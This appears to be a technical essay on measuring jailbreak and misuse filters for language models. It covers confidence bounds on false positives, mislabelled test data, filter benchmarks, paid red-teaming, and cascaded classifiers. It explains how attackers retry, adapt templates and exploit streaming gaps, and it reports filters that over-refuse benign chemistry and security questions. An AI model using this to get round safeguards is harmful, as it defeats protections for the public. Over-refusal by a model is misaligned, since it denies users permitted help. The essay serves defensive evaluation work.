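Measuring a low false positive rate takes many benign prompts. If a filter wrongly blocks a fraction F of benign prompts, the chance that it blocks none of n independent ones is (1 − F)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when F exceeds about 3/n, so a test with no wrongful refusals gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer therefore needs a test in which the filter blocks none of about 3,000 benign prompts.

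Five defences refused none of SkillShield's 731 tasks, so 3/n puts the upper limit on their false positive rates at 0.41%. SkillShield ran those tasks with six models, but the 4,386 runs aren't independent, because a defence that wrongly refuses a harmless task with one model may also refuse it with another. *BACGUARD* (2026), which protects web applications from users who try to reach other people's data, blocked none of 1,732 benign requests. It gives an upper limit of 0.22%, which matches the Wilson interval, a common formula for the uncertainty of a percentage. The 3/n formula would give a less cautious 0.17%.

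When a test does find errors, the range stays wide:

| Wrongful refusals | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3,000 | 0% | up to 0.1% (one-sided) |
| 1 of 1,000 (filter B) | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 of 500 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 12 of 250 (ARBITER on XSTest) | 4.8% | 2.5% to 8.2% |
| 13 of 25 (GPT-4 on one XSTest type) | 52% | 31% to 72% |

Filter B's single error could therefore mean anything from a few hundred to about 56,000 wrongful refusals in 10 million daily requests. Comparing two filters takes even more prompts. If the two samples were independent, a developer would need about 23,500 benign prompts for each filter to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

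Measuring the false positive rate for separate groups of prompts requires enough prompts in each group. XSTest has 25 prompts of each type, so a filter that blocks none of the prompts of one type could still have a true false positive rate of 11% on that type. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1% in each of ten groups, a developer would need to test 30,000 prompts without a false positive.

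Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. OR-Bench contains up to five rewrites of each toxic request, and a filter that blocks one may well block the others. If the filter's decisions within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, a developer could estimate the false positive rate from 1,000 prompts only about as precisely as from 333 unrelated ones.

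Thresholds set on small samples have the same uncertainty. If a developer aims for a 1% false positive rate and sets the threshold at the third-highest of 200 benign scores, the true rate on prompts of the same kind will typically be between 0.3% and 3.6%, by chance alone.

### Attack prompts labelled as benign

A larger test doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a share e of the prompts labelled benign are really attack prompts, which the filter blocks at its usual true positive rate. The measured false positive rate is then

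measured F = (1 − e)F + eT

Suppose a fraction e of the prompts labelled benign are actually attacks, and a filter catches a fraction T of attacks. Even if the filter never refused a benign prompt, its measured false positive rate would be eT, or e if it caught every attack. The mislabelled prompts therefore raise the measured rate more for filters that detect attacks better.

Figures from Cui and colleagues allow a rough estimate of e for OR-Bench. Their three judging models let through 16% of toxic prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts had been toxic, 1.8% of the prompts kept would be toxic. The researchers say the share before judging was below 10%, so e should be below 1.8%. With 1.8% mislabelled, filter B's measured false positive rate would be 1.6% instead of 0.1%, and filter A's would be 6.7% instead of 5%. To measure a rate as low as filter B's, a test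 set needs far fewer than one mislabelled prompt in 1,000.

The hard set may contain a higher share of mislabelled prompts. If 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts were mislabelled, that would be about 1,440 prompts, more than the hard set contains. The hard set keeps only prompts that several models had refused, and models refuse toxic prompts more often than harmless ones, so this selection would tend to concentrate toxic prompts mislabelled as harmless. Some of the "over-refusal" on that set could therefore be correct refusal.

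Wrong labels of this kind are easy to find, because they affect the false positive rate only when the filter blocks the prompt. If filter B blocked 16 of 1,000 prompts labelled benign, a reviewer could read all 16 in a few minutes. The reviewer shouldn't know which filter blocked them, or they might favour the developer's own product when relabelling.

### An audit of five filters

Test sets usually include only one wording of each request. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) notes that researchers mostly judge filters by overall refusal rates and rarely check whether a filter contradicts itself on close paraphrases. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026), Punjabi used paraphrases to audit five filters: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4.

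The audit treats a filter as a statistical test of the hypothesis that a prompt is benign. Blocking a benign prompt is then a Type I error, the rejection of a true hypothesis. A well-designed test limits how often this happens, but none of these filters comes with such a guarantee for its threshold. Punjabi ran the filters on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench's hard set. At their default thresholds, individual filters blocked from 5% to 92% of the paraphrases.

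The method's guarantee assumes that a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the pattern of scores. Each version is then equally likely to get the highest score. With 19 paraphrases, the original would score highest in one case out of 20, so a rule that blocked it only in that case would have a false positive rate of 5%, whatever the filter. In the audit, the ranks were more uneven than chance could explain for all five filters.

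This result also casts doubt on the assumption. If the versions were exchangeable, the ranks would be evenly distributed for any filter, apart from the effect of tied scores. But the versions might not be exchangeable. Prompts entered OR-Bench's hard set because models had refused their exact wording, so a paraphrase could easily look less suspicious than the original. The software that writes the paraphrases could also make them systematically plainer or more formal.

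Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This cut the false positive rate on benign prompts by a factor of up to 7.7, to between 11% and 23%. But detection on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five filters caught only 10% to 14%, no better than the rate at which they blocked harmless prompts. The fifth, Llama Guard 4, caught 42%, which Punjabi interprets as a sign that it has learned to treat paraphrases alike.

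The difference between 5% and 92% is much too large to be due to chance, but 150 prompts are too few to establish a low rate. For a filter that blocked about 5% of them, the 95% interval would run from roughly 2% to 10%. Adding paraphrases narrows the interval less than adding the same number of unrelated prompts would, because a filter will often treat versions of the same request alike. Even a filter that blocked none of the 150 could have a true rate of 2% on prompts of this kind, which is 20 times filter B's rate.

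## What one true positive rate leaves out

A filter's true positive rate depends on which attack prompts are in the test, just as its false positive rate depends on the benign ones. It counts all blocked prompts equally, including those the model would have refused anyway. It also measures only single attempts, while real attackers can try again.

### Harmful content and manipulative form

A prompt can be suspicious because it asks for something harmful, even in plain words, or because it uses a jailbreak template, even around a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Researchers disagree about which of these a filter should block, so the same block can count as correct in one paper and as an error in another. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) labels a harmless request in a jailbreak template as benign, because it measures whether filters recognise harmful intent. Piet and colleagues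 want to detect jailbreaks, so they count a false positive when one of their detectors flags a harmful request that contains no jailbreak.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, scored filters on content and form separately. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. They tested five specialised filters, and also asked six general-purpose models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. These are the results for the five filters and two of the models:

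| System | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful questions caught | Plain benign questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The paper's main table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The paper's breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching at most 3.3% of plain harmful questions in any category, so the 79.9% must refer to jailbreaks.

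LLM Guard's true positive rate would be 80% on a test made up of jailbreaks, 0.2% on one made up of plain harmful questions, and 40% on an equal mix. The paper combines the rates into one score:

BELLS score = ¼ × T (jailbreaks) + ¼ × T (plain questions) + ½ × (1 − F)

This gives LLM Guard 0.70, although it missed nearly every plain harmful question. A filter that blocked nothing would get 0.50.

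The true positive rate for jailbreaks is a weighted average across three families of prompts, and the researchers chose the weights. BELLS has 3,557 harmful jailbreaks built from stories or role-play, 548 with altered or encoded text, and 60 that another model refined, weighted at about 70%, 19% and 11%. A filter that missed all the altered or encoded text and caught everything else would score 81% with these weights, 87% if every prompt counted equally, and 67% if every family counted equally.

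The BELLS score leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, which the researchers consider ambiguous. In their blog post about the study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, they write that most specialised filters flag any question in a jailbreak template, even one about hot chocolate. This must be exaggerated, since the filters caught only 55% to 80% of the harmful jailbreaks.

Waibl and colleagues later found that the median dedicated jailbreak detector they tested blocked 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks, more than any other system, but blocked 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful jailbreaks and blocked 15.9% of the harmless requests. These false positive rates are less precise than one would expect from thousands of prompts, because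 one part of the test wraps a single harmless sentence in hundreds of different ways.

If the researchers had labelled every jailbreak wrapper as an attack, Lakera Guard's false positives on these prompts would have counted as correct blocks. A provider could reasonably prefer that rule, since someone who tests a jailbreak on a harmless question may use it on a harmful one next. But the provider then needs a test set labelled by the same rule.

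Results on the newer benchmark also revise the conclusion that general-purpose models detect misuse better than specialised filters. The specialised filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and blocked none of 300 benign prompts, matching the best general-purpose models. The 2025 study had tested filters such as Prompt Guard and LLM Guard on plain questions, although developers built these filters to find jailbreaks and injected instructions.

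### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

Blocking an attack prevents harm only if the attack would otherwise have worked. Let s be the share of attack prompts that would get a harmful answer without the filter. The filter's added value, V, is the share of those prompts that it blocks. The attack success rate with the filter is then s(1 − V), so

V = 1 − (success rate with the filter / success rate without it)

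T and V can be far apart. Suppose that a model alone refuses 800 of 1,000 attack prompts and answers the other 200. Filter B blocks 850. If these include all 800 that the model would have refused, the filter stops only 50 of the 200 that matter, and its added value is 25%. If it stops all 200, its added value is 100%. The true positive rate is 85% in both cases. In general,

V ≥ 1 − (1 − T) / s

For filter A, this puts the added value at no less than 95% when s is 20%. When s is 1%, the lower limit is zero, because the ten prompts in 1,000 that filter A misses could be exactly the ten that work. A filter's true positive rate therefore becomes less informative about what the filter adds as the model gets better at refusing.

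Obvious attacks are probably easy for the model to refuse and for the filter to catch, which would make V lower than T. But V can also be higher than T. One detector built by Piet and colleagues only examines prompts whose answers a moderation tool has flagged, so it skips jailbreaks that fail. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks in their collection and 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers. Of the jailbreaks their main detector missed, 43% produced no harmful answer.

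A model can even be useful as its own filter. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer prompts that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. They measured this inconsistency at about 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 50% for Mistral Large, though these figures also count cases where a model refuses a prompt it had classified as benign.

### Tests of the model and the filter together

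*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attacks on seven models, with and without six filters. It started from 417 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge whether each attack succeeded.

The DeepInception attack shows that T can be a poor guide to added value. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 73% of the attack's prompts. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded 62% of the time without a filter, and only 26% of attempts passed the filter's checks on both prompt and answer. The filter therefore stopped at least 36 of every 62 attacks that would have succeeded, an added value of at least 58%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack never succeeded, so the filter had nothing to add. The study's pass rate for that model was still 27%, because it counts every attempt the filter doesn't flag, including those where the model gave a harmless answer.

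Xin and colleagues report that two Llama models were harder to jailbreak, but that filters had more trouble detecting successful attacks on them. Their main tables count failed attacks as passes too, so part of the higher pass rate could come from those models refusing more often.

The paper mainly concludes that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack tested. PromptGuard blocked almost all of them, but it also blocked every benign prompt in the study. The better evidence is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which caught most attacks when used as a filter. On plain prompts, o3 caught 99% of harmful requests and blocked 14% of harmless ones on the same topics, while LlamaGuard caught 96% and blocked 6%.

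*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports something very close to V. Luo and Han counted how many harmful requests each attack got answered within a fixed number of queries, without and then with defences, and calculated the percentage reduction. They chose five of 19 attacks as representative and averaged the reductions across those five.

The best single prompt filter, WildGuard, reduced jailbreak success by 79.9% on average on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Adding PromptGuard raised this to 86.7%. A much larger combination, with filters on both prompts and answers and a safety reminder between them, reached 97.4%. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the large combination reduced success by 100% and the pair of filters by 90.4%. But the large combination made the model refuse 7.6% of XSTest's safe questions. The model refused 1.2% with the pair and none without defences.

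An average of percentage reductions can hide how often each attack succeeded before the defence was added. An attack whose success rate falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one whose rate falls from 100% to zero. Luo and Han used older models to select their defences because attacks often succeed against those models. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, the success rate was already close to zero, which left little to reduce. A filter's added value is therefore hardest to measure on the models that best resist published attacks.

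Old jailbreaks cause the same problem. Three well-known role-play jailbreaks never succeeded on GPT-4o in five tries per request, while 7% of the harmful requests succeeded without a jailbreak. A filter that blocked every copy of those jailbreaks would have a true positive rate of 100% on them but would prevent no harmful answers from GPT-4o. Many test sets, including the one from Piet and colleagues, consist largely of jailbreaks from 2023.

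### Errors in judging success

To measure added value, researchers have to decide which answers are harmful, and they usually leave this to an automatic judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of answers. One set contains 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreak prompts, with explicit refusals removed. People labelled only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. In the other 257, the model answered without giving the attacker what they asked for.

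The JailbreakBench judge had a precision of 64.7% on this set, so more than a third of the attacks it marked as successful had failed according to the human labels. The best judge, JADES, had a false positive rate of 3.9% on this set and 5.8% on the other, which includes refusals. JADES comes from the same work as one of the two datasets, but it also ranked first on the unrelated dataset. HarmBench, the judge Luo and Han used, matched the human labels 88.3% of the time on the set with refusals.

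Judge errors inflate low success rates most. If 1% of attempts really succeed and the judge wrongly counts 5.8% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be about 7%. The error may be smaller when most failures are clear refusals, which are easy to judge.

Errors also distort the comparison between filters. Suppose that a filter blocks 95% of the attempts that really succeed and 50% of those that only appear to. With a judge whose precision is 64.7%, the measured added value is

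0.647 × 95% + 0.353 × 50% = 79%

The filter loses 16 points partly for letting through useless answers. A cruder filter that blocked 90% of both useless answers and real successes would score 90% and look better, although it would stop fewer real successes. Better judges reduce this problem, but people also disagree about what counts as success. Mu counts a partly successful answer as a success, and a stricter rule would change both the human labels and the judges' scores.

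### How detection changes over time

A detector's true positive rate can also fall over time, so a test in its first weeks may overstate how well it will work later. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their 2023 data and left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on the latest prompts as labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.8% without retraining. In the last month, the rates were 99.7% and 94.5%. Using human labels for every prompt gave no better result than using the detector's own labels.

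This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were sampled from 76 templates on one website, according to how popular each template was with the site's users, so much of the change was in which known templates were popular. Retraining also needed a good initial detector. When the researchers labelled only the first week by hand, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% caught when humans labelled data every week.

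The retrained detector handles sudden changes less well. On two kinds of automatically generated attack that weren't in its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A detector that labels its own training data would record most of these attacks as benign and then train on the wrong labels. The researchers' other detector puts different harmful requests into a suspicious template to see whether a model answers them. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, so it could alert staff to new jailbreaks even though it performs worse on familiar ones.

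### Attackers who try again

If attempts were independent and a filter blocked each with probability T, the chance of getting at least one of n attempts past it would be 1 − Tⁿ. For 20 attempts, that chance is 18% for filter A and 96% for filter B. An attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to get past filter A and about seven to get past filter B. This is a disadvantage of filter B no matter how few benign requests it blocks.

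Real attempts aren't independent. Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests to several models, repeating each request up to 80 times without any added filter. The last column shows what the five-try result would imply if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed:

| Model | Requests answered within 5 tries | Within 80 tries | Prediction for 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 67% | over 99% |
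| GPT-4o | 7% | 11% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 9% | 56% |

The prediction fails because the chance of success differs between requests. The models answered some requests within a few tries and refused others every time. Filters can be even more consistent, because many always give the same prompt the same score. If every attacker sent one unchanged prompt 20 times, only 15% of them would get past filter B.

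Most attackers would vary their prompts, so the real figure lies between these extremes. Suppose filter B blocks 99% of attempts by half of the attackers and 71% by the other half, which averages 85%. After 20 tries, 18% of the first half and nearly all of the second would have got through, or 59% of all attackers. Readers can't tell from the average true positive rate whether the odds vary like this or are the same for every attacker. Researchers can instead report the share of attackers, or of harmful requests, that succeed within a stated number of tries, as Luo and Han do.

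Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps attackers. When a prompt is blocked, they learn that something in it gave it away. When one succeeds, they can use it as a template for later requests. People also share jailbreaks that work, so a single miss in a test of 1,000 prompts might correspond to thousands of successful attempts after deployment.

However, repeated blocks expose an account. If a provider suspended accounts after five blocks and attempts were independent, an attacker with one account would have a 5% chance of getting past filter A before being suspended, and a 56% chance of getting past filter B. Four accounts would bring the chance against filter B back to 96%, so suspension works only if new accounts are hard to get. Providers may also apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, which Luo and Han give as one reason for not concentrating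 on the most advanced commercial models.

Such a rule is practical only with a low false positive rate. Someone who sends 1,000 benign requests can expect about 50 wrongful refusals from filter A and would almost certainly lose their account. With filter B they can expect one, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4% if the errors are independent. Errors often won't be independent, because each person tends to keep asking about the same subjects. A biologist whose requests the filter blocks 40% of the time would reach five blocks after about a dozen requests.

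### Adaptive attackers and unequal harm

Most of these tests don't include an attacker who studies the filter and adjusts to it. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Waibl and colleagues leave out attacks tuned to a particular model through repeated trials. Luo and Han chose their attacks on undefended models and acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at specific defences. A determined attacker will probably do better than the published rates suggest, so developers also hire experts to attack their deployed systems.

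However, evading a filter can make an attack less effective, because a prompt written to get past the filter may be one that the model refuses or misunderstands. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks avoided detection but produced fewer harmful answers. An evaluation with adaptive attackers should therefore measure how often attacks succeed against the whole system.

The true positive rate also treats every attack prompt as equally serious. Suppose that 1% of attack prompts ask for help that could do 1,000 times as much harm as the rest. If filter B catches 40% of these and 85.5% of the others, its true positive rate is still 85%. Weighting each prompt by its potential harm gives

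(0.01 × 1,000 × 40% + 0.99 × 85.5%) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) = 44%

Nobody can measure the factor of 1,000 precisely, and people will disagree about it. An ordinary average doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every prompt the same weight. A developer can avoid choosing exact weights by reporting the true positive rate separately for each type of harm.

In the BELLS results, which system detects more harmful questions depends on the category of harm. The benchmark has about 30 plain harmful questions in each of 11 categories, which range from unqualified expert advice to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Lakera Guard caught 13 of the 30 expert advice questions, while DeepSeek V3 caught one. On the weapons questions, Lakera Guard caught 19 of 30 and DeepSeek V3 caught all 30. A provider worried mainly about weapons would prefer DeepSeek V3, although 30 questions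 are too few to rule out that it misses nearly 10% of such questions.

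## How developers measure filters on real traffic

A provider can run a filter on the requests its users send, which have the real share of attacks and the real variety of benign requests that a test set has to imitate. But live requests aren't labelled, so the provider can count refusals without knowing which were errors. Anthropic has published live refusal rates for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, along with the results of paying people to attack them.

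### The systems behind the 2025 figures

Sharma and colleagues report results for more than one system, and the best-known numbers come from different ones. The first was a prototype meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. The researchers estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

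The second system covered only chemical weapons, and its training data included many more kinds of harmless request. It refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The paid testers spent their thousands of hours on the first system and never attacked this one, so quoting those hours alongside the 0.38 points combines results from two different filters.

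The researchers also combined the improved training with rules as broad as the prototype's. That version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, so the refusal rate probably depends a lot on how many subjects a filter covers. The paper calls this figure a false positive rate, although some of the refused requests may have been attacks.

The researchers set the second system's thresholds by trying many combinations for the prompt filter and the answer filter. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, blocking at most 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts, and adding at most 5 percentage points of refusals on OR-Bench.

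The 5,681 held-out attempts used disguises that were absent from the filters' training data. The researchers had discarded attempts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the set contains few that would fail without any defence. The filters cut the attempts' success rate from 86% to less than 5%, an added value (relative reduction) of at least 94%.

Some blocks came too late, because the answer filter cuts off text that the user is already reading. In a check on 10,000 outputs, the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases the text before the cut was already harmful. Counting those as failures lowers that figure to about 95.5%. Human testing of the prototype exposed a related fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, until the researchers found that the software kept sending up to 128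 tokens after the filter had flagged the output.

The 0.38-point increase corresponds to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. The 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.59 points, or 23,000 to 59,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations. The figure measures how much the filter changes for users. It leaves out conversations the filter blocked but the model would have refused anyway, so the share of traffic that the filter blocks may be larger.

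The researchers also ran the system on chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set.

| Requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, beyond the model's own refusals |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

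The last rate is about 70 times the first. Questions like those in GPQA can have made up at most about 1.5% of Claude.ai conversations, because a larger share would by itself have pushed the increase above 0.38 points. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifier's limited ability to handle difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of detection, which supports that explanation.

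The filters added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This estimate is based on Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, in which prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. The percentage would be different for an assistant with shorter prompts or longer answers.

### Shadow deployment

A provider can measure how many requests a new filter would block, without affecting users, by running it in a shadow deployment. The filter scores live requests and records which ones it would have blocked, but doesn't block them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

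They don't report how many requests that was. Even one million requests would have produced about 500 flags, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.046% to 0.055%. Sampling error made the 2025 estimate very imprecise, but it probably matters very little in a month of traffic to a large assistant.

An active filter's refusal rate could be higher or lower than its flag rate in a shadow deployment, because refusals can change what users send next. In a shadow deployment, someone whose request the filter flags still gets an answer and moves on. Once the filter is active, the same person may rephrase the request several times, and the filter may refuse each version. An attacker may do the same, or may give up and go elsewhere. Conversations that an active filter would have stopped also continue in a shadow deployment, and their later messages can trigger more flags.

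The paper is inconsistent about which period its refusal rates come from. According to the main text, the 0.05% comes from the month of shadow deployment, but a caption in the appendix dates the refusal rates to the first week after deployment.

### What a refusal rate shows about errors

Wrongful refusals can't outnumber all refusals. If q is the production refusal rate, then (1 − π)F is at most q, which gives

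F ≤ q / (1 − π)

When attacks are rare, the right-hand side is almost exactly q. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, the false positive rate can be at most 0.05%, or 0.0505% if as many as 1% of requests are attacks. The provider can establish this limit without labelling any requests, and it holds however reviewers would classify borderline cases. Filter B blocks 0.1% of benign requests, so its refusal rate could not be as low as 0.05%.

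The refusal rate doesn't reveal precision. A system that blocks 0.05% of 10 million daily requests blocks 5,000 of them, and all of these cases fit that number:

| Base rate | True positive rate | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Benign requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 85% | 850 | 150 | 4,150 | 17% |
| 0.05% | 85% | 4,250 | 750 | 750 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
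| 0.1% | 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 10% |

The filter in the last row is nearly useless, but it has the same refusal rate as the others. Developers could tell these cases apart only with labelled requests, and neither Anthropic paper reports what share of the blocked requests were attacks.

A very high refusal rate is more informative because it limits how precise the filter can be. Correct refusals can't outnumber attacks, so if attacks make up a share π of traffic and the filter refuses a share q, precision is at most π / q. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of traffic. Even if 1% of that traffic had been attacks, at most about one refusal in 44 could have been correct.

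### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems: their own version of the 2025 design, one that uses the exchange classifier, a two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers, and the final system. Paid testers tried to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

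The intervals in this table are calculated from the paper's counts, on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently:

| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Live refusals | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
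| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

All four intervals overlap, so the counts can't support a firm ranking. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the first, chance would produce a result at least this good about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the first. Chance alone would produce an improvement this large about 4% or 5% of the time. This is fair evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

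The test conditions also differed. The systems guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with the grading criteria, to practise on. It also stopped charging queries to the testers' credit and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes could have moved the rate in either direction, because better preparation would help testers find vulnerabilities in fewer queries, but free queries would encourage them to use more.

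The query count depends partly on the filter itself. To exclude people who used the access for other purposes, the researchers counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A more lenient filter would leave more users below that threshold, so fewer queries would count and its discovery rate would look worse.

A bounty programme also can't show that a vulnerability doesn't exist. No participant found a universal jailbreak against the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper mentions this only in a footnote.

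The final system refused 0.050% of traffic, more than the two intermediate systems, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. At 10 million requests a day, it would refuse about 1,400 more than the cascade. The extra refusals could be attacks that the cascade missed or harmless requests, or the difference may come from measuring the systems at different times. The refusal rates alone don't show which. The final system's clear advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute.

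Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a fall of 87%. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the fall from that figure is about 32%. The two papers also measure slightly different things, since the 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations and the 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the system flagged. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, models or ways of counting.

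A threshold set on a public dataset can give a different refusal rate in production. The first two systems were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but their production refusal rates were lower than expected and differed by a factor of nearly two. The rates may have been lower because WildChat contains more toxic requests and jailbreaks than Anthropic's own traffic. The paper gives no WildChat target for the final system.

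### How two stages change the base rate

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. During the shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a small language model trained for the task.

The second stage sees a much higher share of attacks than the first. If the first stage sends on a share e of all requests and a share T₁ of the attacks, the base rate at the second stage is

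π₂ = πT₁ / e

With e at 5.5%, the base rate rises by a factor of about 18 (1 / 0.055) if the first stage catches every attack, and about 16 if it catches 90%. A base rate of 0.1% would thus become at most 1.8%.

Out of 10 million daily requests, the probe would send 550,000 to the second stage. At a base rate of 0.1%, at most 10,000 of these would be attacks and at least 540,000 would be benign. The whole system refuses about 5,000 requests, fewer than one in 100 of those sent on. The second stage can therefore wrongly block a much larger share of the benign requests it receives than a filter working alone could. If it blocked 0.9% of them, the overall false positive rate would still be about 0.05%.

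The higher base rate doesn't guarantee better precision. Suppose filter B is the second stage, and it receives all 10,000 attacks and blocks 8,500 of them. If it still blocked only 0.1% of benign requests, it would block 540 of the 540,000 it received, and its precision would be 94%. But the first stage sends on the requests that look most suspicious, and these may include all 9,990 benign requests that filter B would have blocked by itself. In that case filter B would still block all 9,990, so its precision would stay at 46% and the cascade would only save computation.

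Precision improves only to the extent that the two stages mistake different benign requests for attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about wrongful refusals. They also found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though all had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. They don't report how often the final system refuses such requests.

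The true positive rate of a cascade is T₁ × T₂, where T₁ is the share of attacks that the first stage sends on and T₂ is the share of those that the second stage catches. In Anthropic's final system, the first stage is a probe, and its score also has 55% of the weight in the final score for the exchanges it sends on. An attacker who lowers the probe's score therefore makes the exchange less likely to reach the second stage, and also lowers its final score if it gets there.

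OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a first classifier decides only whether a text is about cybersecurity and a second model decides whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. Filtering by topic also raises the base rate of harmful requests at the second stage, but the benign requests there come mostly from people with an ordinary interest in security. If 5% of traffic were about cybersecurity and the second model wrongly blocked 1% of it, the overall false positive rate would be 0.05%, while security workers would face a rate of 1%, 20 times as high.

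### What OpenAI's system cards report

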